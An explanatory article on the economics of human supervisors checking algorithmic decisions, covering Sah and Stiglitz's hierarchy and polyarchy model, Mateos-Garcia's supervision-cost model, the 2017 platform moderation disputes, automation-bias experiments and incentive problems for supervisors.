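# Algorithmic fallibility in economic organisation: why human supervisors of automated decisions make different errors than machines

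## How a second check changes an organisation's errors

Organisations let algorithms make many decisions that clerks, editors and officials used to make, such as whether to pay an insurance claim, whether to keep a video online and which applicants to interview. Because algorithms make mistakes, many of these organisations also employ supervisors, who check an algorithm's decisions and can override them, meaning replace them with different ones. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1980s as a problem of combining several fallible judges, though the early work did not include machines.

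An automated passport gate compares the traveller's face with the passport photograph, computes a similarity score, and opens if the score is above a set threshold. If the gate stays shut for the passport's rightful owner, it has made a wrong refusal, which means turning down, removing or penalising a case that deserved acceptance. If it opens for someone carrying another person's passport, it has made a wrong acceptance, which means letting through a case that the organisation should have stopped. The error profile of a decision process is how many errors of each kind it makes and on which cases they fall. A gate that wrongly turns away ten tourists a day makes as many errors as one that admits ten impostors a day, but their error profiles are very different.

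Doctors describe test errors as false positives and false negatives, but the meaning of those terms depends on what a test is meant to detect. A cancer scan is meant to detect disease, so a false positive alarms a healthy patient and a false negative sends a sick one home. Face recognition is meant to detect a match, so a false positive admits an impostor. The same term can describe opposite mistakes, which is a good reason to speak of refusals and acceptances instead.

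### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The basic arithmetic comes from *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), by the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. They complained that the manager in standard economics looks up the right technique in a book of blueprints and never gets it wrong. They started from fallible managers and asked how their mistakes combine in different organisations.

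In their model, an organisation faces a large number of projects. A fraction α are good and would earn x₁ each, and the rest are bad and would lose x₂ each. A decision maker approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, and p₂ is smaller than p₁, so the decision maker can tell the projects apart to some extent. Colleagues tell each other only their verdict, yes or no.

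Two such people can be organised as a hierarchy or a polyarchy. In a hierarchy, both must approve a project, and the second person sees only what the first has approved. A good project is therefore accepted with probability p₁² and a bad one with probability p₂². In a polyarchy, either person can approve a project, and the second sees those the first has rejected. A project that each person would approve with probability p is therefore accepted with probability p + (1 − p)p, which equals p(2 − p). *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes the second check as a hurdle in a hierarchy and a second chance in a polyarchy. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.3, the hierarchy accepts 64% of good projects and 9% of bad ones, while the polyarchy accepts 96% and 51%.

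Which form is better? When both people agree, the two organisations do the same thing, so everything turns on the split decisions. A project of either type splits the pair with probability 2p(1 − p). If the average split project is worth having, the organisation should accept it, and a polyarchy does exactly that. The polyarchy therefore earns more when

α · x₁ · p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) · x₂ · p₂(1 − p₂)

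and the hierarchy earns more when the inequality runs the other way. A larger share of bad projects, or a larger loss from each, favours the hierarchy. There is an instructive special case in which the potential gains and losses balance, so that accepting everything would just break even. Then the condition reduces to comparing 1 − p₁, the chance of a wrong refusal, with p₂, the chance of a wrong acceptance. If individual reviewers are more prone to wrong refusals, the polyarchy wins; if they are more prone to wrong acceptances, the hierarchy does. A good structure leans against the habits of the people in it.

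Sah and Stiglitz also showed that fallible people can, in principle, make an infallible organisation. A hierarchy improves the mix of projects but rejects many good ones, and combining hierarchies in a polyarchy recovers some of them. Suppose two pairs of people each work as a hierarchy, and the organisation accepts whatever either pair approves. With the same figures as before, these four people accept 87% of good projects and 17% of bad ones, which beats a single person on both counts. Replacing each person with a group of four arranged in the same way gives sixteen people, who accept 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones. Repeating the step gives sixty-four people, who accept 99% and less than 1%. In general, m parallel hierarchies of n people each accept a project with probability 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ, where p is the probability that one person accepts it. With a suitable choice of n and m,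 the method works for any reviewers who do better than chance.

Cost stops organisations from doing this. In the example, each step can take up to four times as many reviews as the one before, and the gains shrink. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, accounted explicitly for the cost of evaluation and found that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when each evaluation costs more or the incoming projects are better. The order of work also affects the cost. In a committee, every member reviews every project, while in a two-person hierarchy the second person reviews only what the first approved, and in a polyarchy only what the first refused.

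### A machine and a person

The same arithmetic applies if one or both judges are machines. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper on how firms combine their members' judgements, proposes treating an AI system as another member with its own error profile. A firm can use the system as a gatekeeper (its approval is necessary) or as a spotter (its approval is enough). The economist Juan Mateos-Garcia has likewise applied Sah and Stiglitz's framework to algorithms and their supervisors.

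In this invented example, an organisation receives 1,000 applications, of which 900 are good and 100 are bad. The machine accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The person is less accurate on both, accepting 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

| Arrangement | Wrong refusals | Wrong acceptances | Cases the person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45 | 20 | 0 |
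| Person must approve what the machine accepted | about 131 | 6 | 875 |
| Person reviews what the machine refused | about 5 | 44 | 125 |
| Person decides every case afresh | 90 | 30 | 1,000 |

The second row shows a hierarchy. The machine accepts 855 good applications and 20 bad ones. The person then refuses a tenth of the good ones, about 86, in addition to the 45 the machine had already refused, and accepts 30% of the bad ones, which is 6. The third row shows a polyarchy. The machine refuses 45 good applications and 80 bad ones. The person then accepts 90% of the good ones, leaving about 5 wrongly refused, but also accepts 24 of the bad ones, in addition to the 20 the machine had already accepted.

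A supervisor who is worse than the machine at everything can still remove most of one kind of error, but will add errors of the other kind. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind does. The hierarchy prevents 14 wrong acceptances and causes about 86 wrong refusals, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does more than about six times the harm of a wrong refusal. The polyarchy prevents about 41 wrong refusals and causes 24 wrong acceptances, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does less than about 1.7 times the harm of a wrong refusal. Between those two ratios, the organisation does best to let the machine decide alone, even if the supervisor is unpaid.

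The original model has no such middle range because its two reviewers are identical, so when they disagree, it doesn't matter which one says yes. It does matter when one reviewer is a machine and the other is a person. In this example, about 86% of applications are good when the machine accepts and the person objects, but only about 63% are good when the machine refuses and the person would accept. An organisation could reasonably follow the person's verdict in one case and ignore it in the other.

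The last row of the table shows the result of giving the supervisor the final word on every case, as many organisations do. If the supervisor judges each case independently, the machine's work is wasted and the organisation ends up with the supervisor's error profile. The supervisor corrects about 55 of the machine's 65 errors but overturns about 110 of its 935 correct decisions. Zhong (2025), in *Optimal Integration*, analyses chains of decision makers in which each layer can correct existing errors and introduce new ones, and finds that the layer with the highest ratio of correcting ability to new errors should come last. By that rule, the machine in the example should check the person. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) discusses Zhong's result and predicts that the final decision makers will be human for now, but does not present this as inevitable.

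A perfect supervisor, who accepted every good application and no bad one, would add no errors to the machine's. As the second hurdle, this supervisor would leave 45 wrong refusals and no wrong acceptances. As the second chance, they would leave 20 wrong acceptances and no wrong refusals. Some designs come close to assuming such a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes sending only the machine's uncertain cases to human reviewers and, in counting the resulting errors, assumes that reviewers identify negative cases perfectly.

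A real supervisor's rates will probably not stay at 90% and 30% wherever the organisation places the supervisor. About 98% of the 875 applications that the machine accepted are good, compared with 36% of the 125 that it refused. A sensible reviewer who knows this should be harder to convince when reviewing the refused applications. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, made the same observation about firms in a market, each of which knows that another firm has already rejected some of the proposals it receives. In the cases they solved, reviewers in a polyarchy chose stricter standards than reviewers in a hierarchy.

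An organisation can also change the machine's error rates without a supervisor, and more predictably. Most classifiers produce a score, and the organisation picks the cut-off. A passport gate with a lower cut-off will turn away fewer rightful owners and admit more impostors. A fair test of a human check therefore compares it with the same machine at its best cut-off, a comparison that advocates of human review often omit.

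### When the errors coincide

Every multiplication so far assumes that the chance of one reviewer erring on a given project does not depend on whether another reviewer has erred on it, an assumption Sah states explicitly in his 1991 article. In the passport example, this means assuming that an impostor who fools the software is no more likely than any other impostor to fool the officer.

A second check fails most plainly when the person copies the machine. If the person in the invented example simply repeats the machine's answer, the result is 45 wrong refusals and 20 wrong acceptances in every arrangement, as if nobody had checked. A person who copies half the time, at random, and otherwise judges independently has half the effect of someone who always judges independently. When this person acts as a second hurdle, the result is about 88 wrong refusals and 13 wrong acceptances; as a second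 chance, it is about 25 and 32. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models copying in the same way in its simulations, varying it from complete independence to a follower who always copies the leader.

Two judges can also make the same error without any contact, because some cases are hard for both. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of portraits. Most pairs showed two different people whom one of four commercial face recognition programs would have wrongly matched at a given security setting. The volunteers never saw a program's result, so they could not copy it. At the lower setting, where the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches. At the higher setting, where it wrongly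 matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs, they missed 21%.

A human check thus removed about four fifths of the wrong acceptances even at the strict setting, but it worked least well on the rare errors that a strict setting leaves behind. The miss rate also varied nearly twofold among the four programs, although their overall accuracy was comparable, so a buyer could not judge from accuracy alone how well people can check a program. The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine pairs. This figure calls for caution because the researchers had deliberately picked genuine pairs with low similarity scores, and three quarters of the pairs that each volunteer saw showed different people, which may have nudged answers towards "different". Still, a second check is expected to increase wrong rejections, because a genuine pair must pass both checks to be accepted.

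Berger and colleagues compared people's errors with machines' errors by reanalysing six datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. In all six, people and machines agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. In every dataset except the one on rearrest, people agreed with one another even more than with the machine, which supports using a person and a machine together rather than several people. They tested an arrangement in which one person and the machine decide separately and a second person settles disagreements. It beat a majority vote of three people in every dataset, by between 2.3 and 10.4 percentage points, but it also did worse than the machine alone in every dataset.

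A second machine is a cheaper check than a person, but often a poor one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) extends Sah and Stiglitz's model to correlated errors and measures the correlations among 28 language models that judged facts, sums, computer code and common misconceptions. On its scale, 0 means that the judges are independent and 1 means that their underlying scores move together perfectly. Repeated runs of the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and a majority vote of three such runs barely reduced the losses from error. Openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6, so they offer a partly independent second opinion.

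Their model treats shared mistakes on bad cases separately from shared mistakes on good ones. Shared mistakes on bad cases weaken a second hurdle, which exists to stop those cases, while shared mistakes on good cases weaken a second chance, which exists to rescue them. A supervisor who spots different frauds from the machine but suspects the same honest claimants would therefore be useful as a second hurdle but nearly useless for appeals.

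### Why a person might err differently

A supervisor's value therefore depends on making mistakes in different cases from the machine, and the arithmetic assumes this difference. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), a critique of AI policy, points out that a machine's unreliability does not justify human oversight until someone has examined whether human involvement improves the outcome.

Several explanations for the difference are possible, and each can be tested against real cases. A supervisor may have private information, meaning facts relevant to a case that the supervisor can see and the algorithm cannot. Whether this helps depends on whether such facts exist in a given job and whether the supervisor uses them well. Incentives, which Sah and Stiglitz deliberately set aside, may also matter. A supervisor who is blamed for fraudulent payments, but never for denying honest claims, may refuse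 too many claims. A supervisor who has watched a machine be right for hours may stop paying attention. The machine's answer may also act as an anchor, a starting point from which the supervisor adjusts too little. At the extreme this becomes automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or failing to look beyond it, when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Expectations could have the opposite effect, because people who forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a program's may show algorithm aversion. This means choosing a human judge over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Automation bias leads to too few overrides and algorithm aversion to too many, and the same office may well have both problems in different cases.

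## An economic model of when supervision pays

Supervisors cost money, so a check can improve an organisation's decisions and still not be worth having. Juan Mateos-Garcia, then at the British innovation foundation Nesta, built a small model of this trade-off. It first appeared in a Nesta blog post, *To err is algorithm* (2017), which Robohub reprinted. The model is inspired by Sah and Stiglitz but replaces their large projects with a stream of small automated decisions. Its example is a company that matches adverts with millions of online videos, and most readers at the time would have recognised the company.

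### The platform disputes of 2017

That March, advertisers found their adverts beside hateful videos on YouTube, which Google owns. The British government suspended its YouTube advertising after some public-sector adverts appeared next to homophobic and antisemitic videos. Marks & Spencer, HSBC, McDonald's and the BBC also stopped advertising, according to Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). Google apologised. Britain was its largest market outside the United States, worth $7.8 billion in 2016.

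Google could not have had people watch every video. Users were uploading 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day. Watching it all once would take 72,000 people, each viewing for eight hours a day with no breaks or days off. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler (2017), promised in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* to hire "significant numbers of people" and to develop new machine-learning tools for reviewing questionable content.

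In April, YouTube also reduced the number of decisions it had to make by refusing to run adverts on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. The data firm Pex estimated that 164.5 million channels, or 88% of the total, fell below that line, according to AdNews.

Facebook had a similar problem with violent videos. A father in Thailand had broadcast himself killing his daughter, and the video stayed up for more than a day and drew 370,000 views. In May the company said it would add 3,000 people over the next year to the 4,500 who already reviewed posts (Reuters, *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video*, 2017). Fortune (2017) doubted that this would be enough for nearly 2 billion users. With the new staff, Facebook would have one reviewer for roughly every 270,000 users.

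### When to use the algorithm

The model starts without any supervisor. The algorithm makes the correct decision with probability a, its accuracy. A correct decision earns a reward r, and an error costs a penalty p. The expected value of a decision is therefore

E = ar − (1 − a)p

which is positive when

a/(1 − a) > p/r

The left side is the odds that the algorithm is right. If a good match earns 1 and a bad one costs 9, the odds must be better than 9 to 1, so the algorithm must be more than 90% accurate. If a bad match costs 99, it must be more than 99% accurate. But if a bad match costs only 0.25, an algorithm that is right just over a fifth of the time is worth using. This is why viewers see so many useless film recommendations, which take almost no effort to ignore.

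Mateos-Garcia used the rule to explain YouTube's new threshold, which he described as applying to individual videos rather than channels. Adverts on little-watched videos earn little, and many such videos are of dubious quality, so p/r is high and the company does better not to make the match. YouTube's stated reason was that 10,000 views provide enough information to judge whether a channel is legitimate, which in the model means a higher a. The two explanations are compatible, since the threshold removes the decisions with the worst ratio of penalty to reward and gives the company better evidence for the rest. The threshold also wrongly refuses every harmless small channel, which mostly harms the people who run them.

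### A supervisor who never errs

The company can now hire people to check the matches. Coverage, written k, is the share of the algorithm's decisions that a supervisor checks. Mateos-Garcia at first assumes that supervisors correct every error they see and never spoil a correct decision. There are then three possible outcomes. The algorithm is right with probability a and earns r. It is wrong but checked with probability (1 − a)k, and the correction also earns r. It is wrong and unchecked with probability (1 − a)(1 − k), which costs p. If coverage k costs c(k) per decision, the expected value is

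Eₛ = ar + (1 − a)kr − (1 − a)(1 − k)p − c(k)

Subtracting the value without supervision leaves the gain from supervision, which is positive when

(r + p)(1 − a)k > c(k)

The blog post gives the same rule, but a misprint in the preceding line applies the penalty to the errors that supervisors corrected instead of those they never saw. The sum r + p appears because each correction earns a reward and avoids a penalty.

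With r = 1 and p = 9, a check is worth 1.0 when the algorithm is 90% accurate and 0.1 when it is 99% accurate. If each check costs 0.4, checking pays only when the algorithm is less than 96% accurate. The supervisor is equally good at every level of accuracy, but at 99% they have to look at a hundred matches, on average, to find one error. If the stakes are higher, so that p is 99 instead of 9, a check at 99% accuracy is worth 1.0.

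If every check costs the same, k cancels out of the rule, and the company should check everything or nothing. Checking only some decisions, as most organisations do, needs a further justification, such as that checks become more expensive as coverage grows, or that the company can identify the decisions most likely to be wrong.

### A supervisor who errs

Mateos-Garcia calls it "a very strong assumption" that supervisors are perfect. He suggests that human error makes them less worth hiring, just as lower productivity would. This is right for the errors they miss, but a supervisor who changes correct decisions can give a check a negative value, while low productivity can only reduce its value towards zero.

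Two rates describe such a supervisor. The detection rate, d, is the share of the algorithm's checked errors that the supervisor corrects. The false-override rate, f, is the share of its checked correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly changes. Neither rate means much without the other. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker with no limit on false alarms and no penalty for them could detect every error by rejecting everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, likewise treat oversight as a signal detection problem, a term from psychology for the task of telling a signal from noise.

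The formula below extends Mateos-Garcia's model and does not appear in his post. Take a two-way decision, in which one option is right and the other wrong, so that overriding an error always produces a correct decision and overriding a correct decision always produces an error. Each correction gains r + p and each false override loses r + p. Before wages, a check therefore gains

(r + p)[(1 − a)d − af]

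Suppose the supervisor catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct decisions, with r = 1 and p = 9 as before.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 checks | Correct decisions spoiled per 1,000 checks | Gain per check | Gain per check with a perfect supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +0.15 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 30 | about 48 | −0.175 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 6 | about 50 | −0.435 | 0.1 |

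When the machine is 99% accurate, this supervisor turns 10 errors per 1,000 decisions into about 54. The supervisor is no worse at the job than before, but now has few errors to catch and many more correct decisions to spoil. The gain is positive only when a/(1 − a) < d/f, that is, when the machine's accuracy is below d/(d + f), or about 92%. For the person in the previous section who decided every case afresh, the threshold is about 88%. The machine in that case was 93.5% accurate, so the arrangement added errors.

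The turning point does not depend on r or p. When a fallible supervisor makes two-way decisions, higher stakes magnify the supervisor's effect, making the check more valuable below the turning point and more damaging above it. Organisations often insist on human review because the stakes are high, and the model supports this reasoning when the supervisor is perfect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related result from different premises. In its model, people treat the machine's information as more independent of their own than it is, a mistake called correlation neglect. The paper proves that when people make this mistake, a machine above some threshold of capability does better alone than the person does, with or without its help. When the two rely on largely the same information, that threshold is no higher than the person's own ability. Training or interface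 design that reduces the mistake raises the threshold, so the organisation can partly control it.

The same is true of d/(d + f), because a sensible supervisor would demand stronger evidence before an override as the algorithm improved. In the standard model of signal detection, with bell-shaped noise, a supervisor who can achieve 60% detection with 5% false overrides could instead achieve about 25% with 0.5%, or about 12% with 0.1%. With the 99% accurate algorithm, the first alternative still loses about 0.02 per check, and the second gains about 0.002. So a cautious supervisor can avoid making a very accurate algorithm's decisions worse, but mostly by leaving them alone, and the gain would hardly cover the supervisor's wages.

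Checking only selected decisions works better than checking all of them. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, recommends sending cases to a person when an automated score falls below a set confidence level. Suppose the 99% accurate algorithm marks 50 of every 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and these contain 6 of its 10 errors. Its accuracy on the marked cases is 88%, which is below the supervisor's turning point. Checking those 50 gains 14, while checking all 1,000 loses 435. The gain depends on the algorithm marking the cases where it is most likely to be wrong. It also depends on the supervisor being no less accurate on difficult cases than on others, which the face-recognition results in the previous section give some reason to doubt.

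### Checking only what the algorithm accepted

A company could instead ask its supervisor to check only the matches the algorithm has accepted, as in the hierarchy of the previous section. Mateos-Garcia's post does not cover this case, but its method still applies. The supervisor can stop a bad match but cannot reinstate a good one that the algorithm has rejected, which changes the value of each override.

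Let q be the share of accepted matches that deserved acceptance, and suppose that a refused match earns nothing and costs nothing. Stopping a bad match then saves p, without also earning r. Stopping a good match forfeits r, without also costing p. Before wages, the supervisor's net contribution per check is

(1 − q)dp − qfr

With the same numbers as before, this is +0.495 when q is 90% and +0.0045 when q is 99%. The turning point is where q/(1 − q) equals dp/(fr), or about 99.1%, compared with about 92% for two-way decisions. The same supervisor, with the same error rate, remains useful at much higher values of q because each mistake does less harm. The turning point now also rises with the penalty for bad matches.

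This suits advertising, where wrongly rejecting a match loses the company a few pennies and it can probably show the advert somewhere else. In a benefits office, it does not hold up as well, because wrongly refusing a claim may leave someone without money for rent. Wrongful refusal then carries a penalty of its own, and as that penalty grows, a false override comes to do as much damage as a missed error, or more.

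The relevant accuracy also depends on which decisions the supervisor checks. The machine in the previous section was right in 93.5% of all cases, but about 98% of the applications it accepted were good. An organisation that used the overall figure to decide whether to check acceptances would expect more than twice as many errors as there were.

### Why growth might make supervision the main cost

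After deciding whether to supervise, the company may want to grow, and Mateos-Garcia expected two obstacles. The first is that accuracy would fall as the number of decisions, n, rises, because a larger system encounters more unusual cases and a popular one gives people more reason to game it. His example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu outbreaks from internet searches and became less accurate when people began to search differently. Algorithms also learn from additional decisions, but he guessed that the losses in accuracy would eventually outweigh the gains.

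He called this a prior, and the post has no data on how accuracy changes with volume. Boing Boing's *Algorithmic decision-making* (2017) replied that opponents who adapt would degrade many systems whether or not accuracy generally falls as volume grows. Extremists try to get past filters, for instance, and trading programs compete with other trading programs. The reply presented this as an omission, although the original post mentions gaming in a sentence. The paper version from that October, also called *To Err is Algorithm* (Mateos-Garcia, 2017), lists gaming among the things that might limit automated decision-making. If odd cases are the problem, a company can stay accurate by staying small, but a determined opponent may attack even a small system if there is enough to gain.

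The other obstacle is labour, because a supervisor checks decisions one at a time, while a data scientist who improves an algorithm improves millions at once. Suppose a supervisor earns £40,000 and makes 100,000 checks a year, so each check costs 40p, and the company checks a tenth of its decisions.

| Decisions a year | Supervisors | Supervisors' wages | Data scientists' wages | Supervisors' share of wages |
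|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | £40,000 | £2 million | 2% |
| 100 million | 100 | £4 million | £2 million | 67% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | £40 million | £4 million | 91% |

Supervision comes to dominate the wage bill even if the data science team doubles, but that alone does not stop the company from growing. In this invented example, supervision costs 4p per decision at every size, so if the millionth decision was worth the 4p, the billionth is too, provided nothing else changes. Growth has a limit only if accuracy falls or each check becomes more expensive. Mateos-Garcia suggested that supervision might become more complicated as it grows, and the paper's abstract refers to "cost inflation", but in the post's equations the limit comes mainly from falling accuracy.

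To find the limit, compare the benefit of one more decision with its cost. If the company makes n decisions with accuracy a, it gets na of them right. One more decision therefore adds a + n(da/dn) correct ones, where da/dn is the change in accuracy per extra decision. Call this sum m, the accuracy at the margin. With coverage k and perfect supervisors, the extra benefit is

kr + m(1 − k)(r + p) − (1 − k)p

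The post prints r instead of kr at the start, which would give the company an additional reward even if it checked nothing. The extra cost is the data scientists' wage times the extra data scientists needed per decision, plus the supervisors' wage times the extra supervisors needed per decision. The post divides by these staffing changes when it should multiply. The company should grow until the extra benefit falls to the extra cost.

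For example, suppose average accuracy starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point for every 100 million decisions, with r = 1 and p = 9, and ignore the cost of data scientists. Without supervisors, the company should stop at 450 million decisions. Its average accuracy is then 94.5%, above the 90% at which a decision breaks even, but its marginal accuracy is exactly 90%. A manager who looked only at the average would expand past this point and lose money on every further decision. If perfect supervisors check half of the decisions at 0.4 per check, the best size rises to 750 million. Supervision can therefore allow a company to grow larger, even while it takes up most of the wage bill.

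The company in this model chooses how many decisions to make. Courts, patent offices and academic journals often cannot, because anyone may send them work. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) models this situation without assuming that accuracy falls. The reviewing load is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. It grows by a constant percentage each year, while hiring adds a constant number of reviewers, so the load must eventually exceed capacity. If the load grows by 30% a year and the office would otherwise hire nobody, doubling the staff delays the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito describes the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the conclusion depends heavily on growth continuing at a compound rate. But the model is still useful for comparing interventions. Hiring more people or cutting the load once delays the overload, while slowing the load's growth delays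 it much longer. Facebook's 3,000 new reviewers and YouTube's threshold were both interventions of the first kind.

Naito objects to using machines as checkers because a fallible machine checker would itself need verification, and because a person who approves its work without looking is certifying something that nobody reviewed. The second objection is strong where the law holds a person responsible. The first also applies to human checkers, and the formula treats both kinds of checker alike, since each has a detection rate d and a false-override rate f. A machine checker costs almost nothing in wages. The serious difficulty is that it may make the same errors as the machine it checks, in which case d will be low.

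### A few checks as an alarm

Mateos-Garcia recommended keeping people involved even where errors do little harm, because an algorithm's accuracy can fall suddenly. Supervisors who are already checking some decisions will then find more errors, each worth correcting, and can warn others that the algorithm needs repair. The YouTube dispute shows why an organisation might need that warning. The mismatched adverts did the company no visible harm until brands noticed them, and it was then penalised for a long series of errors all at once.

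This argument justifies checks that the supervision rule would exclude. The company needs to know a to apply the rule, and it may not find out that a has changed if nobody checks. The checks also have to include decisions that look safe, because an algorithm that is wrong with high confidence about something new will not mark those cases as uncertain. *AI Assurance* recommends reviewing a representative sample of outputs, whatever their automated scores, to catch kinds of failure that the automated tests do not yet cover.

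A small sample can be enough to reveal a fall in accuracy. If a perfect supervisor checks 500 random decisions a week and accuracy falls from 99% to 95%, the number of errors found rises from about 5 to about 25, which is easy to notice. The change is much harder to notice with the fallible supervisor from the earlier example. At 99% accuracy, that person objects to about 28 of the 500 decisions, although most of those 28 are correct, and at 95% accuracy to about 39. Chance alone moves the weekly count by about 5 either way, so the organisation might need several weeks to be confident that accuracy had fallen.

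The organisation could shorten the wait, and prevent the supervisor from spoiling correct decisions, by having a second person examine the objections before anyone acts on them. A supervisor whose overrides do more harm than good can still give useful warnings if the organisation treats their objections as evidence about the algorithm and does not automatically carry them out.

### What the model leaves out

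The model has one accuracy and one penalty, so it treats wrong refusals and wrong acceptances alike. Mateos-Garcia acknowledged this and suggested giving different errors different penalties. He also noted that errors may fall more often on vulnerable people, who suffer more from them, and that supervisors may be less likely to notice those errors. An average penalty would then understate the harm. Some of the harm may also fall outside the organisation. He gave the example of fake news, which harms the public whether or not the platform loses money. A company that counted only its own losses could therefore apply the rule correctly and still supervise too little.

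Rewards and penalties may also change as the company grows. A prominent company's mistakes attract more attention, which raises the penalty, but users may also get used to errors, which lowers it. The penalty for an error can also depend on whether it is publicized together with others. A thousand offensive matches spread over a year may cost YouTube almost nothing, but it may lose a large part of a national market if a newspaper article collects them.

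YouTube, Facebook and Google all gave users tools to report problems, which seems to avoid the cost of supervision. But people have to see something horrendous before they can report it, as the scholar Sarah T. Roberts, quoted in the post, points out. Viewers also cannot report a harmless video that the algorithm removed, because they never see it. Unless uploaders can appeal, user reports will therefore reduce wrong acceptances of harmful videos but not wrong refusals of harmless ones.

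Most of the model's quantities are also hard to measure. The detection rate and the false-override rate are particularly hard, because someone has to establish the right answer independently of both the algorithm and the supervisor. The formula also treats these rates as fixed characteristics of a person, but they probably depend on how hard the supervisor tries, and someone on a fixed wage who checks a thousand decisions to find ten errors has little reason to try hard. In a later essay, which he summarised in Nesta's *The Complex Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Mateos-Garcia described organisations in which people and machines monitor each other, asked whether such arrangements would work, and called for experiments to find out.

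## Paying people to watch a machine that rarely fails

Checking closely for errors is tiring, and when a machine is almost always right, a supervisor who stops checking may go weeks before anything visibly goes wrong. Psychologists studied this problem in control rooms and cockpits long before economists treated it as a question of pay.

### Control rooms and cockpits

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial plants where operators who once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has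 to notice when the alarm fails.

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues measured how much people miss when a machine is helping them. Skitka described the design in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short trials on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but said the gauges and map were always right.

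The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and a student who also missed one of these made an omission error. On six others it gave a wrong instruction, and a student who followed it made a commission error.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
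| Commission errors, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the error rates as a warning to cockpit designers but left out the last row. The aid improved performance overall, since the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer where it failed.

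As supervisors, however, the students added very little. They corrected about 47% of the aid's errors and went wrong on about 6% of the events it had handled correctly. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88, and the students scored 88.7. By the formula in the previous section, people with these rates stop being useful once the machine is more than about 89% accurate.

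The experiment compared an aid with no aid, and the students took part for course credit rather than a bonus, so it does not show that effort falls as a machine improves. Both groups reported trying equally hard. The students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that they had stopped checking.

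Professional pilots made similar errors. On simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a false warning indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. The researchers had reminded them that there were five other indicators of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

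Simple remedies did little. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka found that neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but had no effect on omissions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance, which is discouraging for employers who hope bonuses will make supervisors more vigilant. Pilots who felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel more responsible.

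### The contracting paradox

The economic argument assumes that supervisors can stay alert but will do so only if the reward justifies the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, made this argument in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox.

The firm cannot tell whether a supervisor read a decision carefully before approving it, because the approval looks the same either way. It can eventually see outcomes, so it pays a bonus for correct ones. But if the machine rarely errs, nearly all outcomes will be correct whether or not the supervisor reads anything. Careful work raises the chance of earning the bonus only slightly, so the bonus must be very large to make the effort worthwhile.

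In an invented example, each machine error costs the firm £1,000. A careful check takes effort worth £1 to the supervisor and catches 80% of errors, while approving everything takes no effort and catches none. If the machine errs with probability p, a careful check raises the chance of a correct outcome by 0.8p. To make checking worthwhile for the supervisor, the bonus for each correct decision must therefore be at least £1/(0.8p).

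| Machine's error rate | Smallest bonus that works | Average bonus per decision, careful supervisor | Average bonus per decision, supervisor who approves everything | Value of a careful check to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £12.50 | £12.25 | £11.25 | £80 |
| 1% | £125 | £124.75 | £123.75 | £8 |
| 0.1% | £1,250 | £1,249.75 | £1,248.75 | £0.80 |

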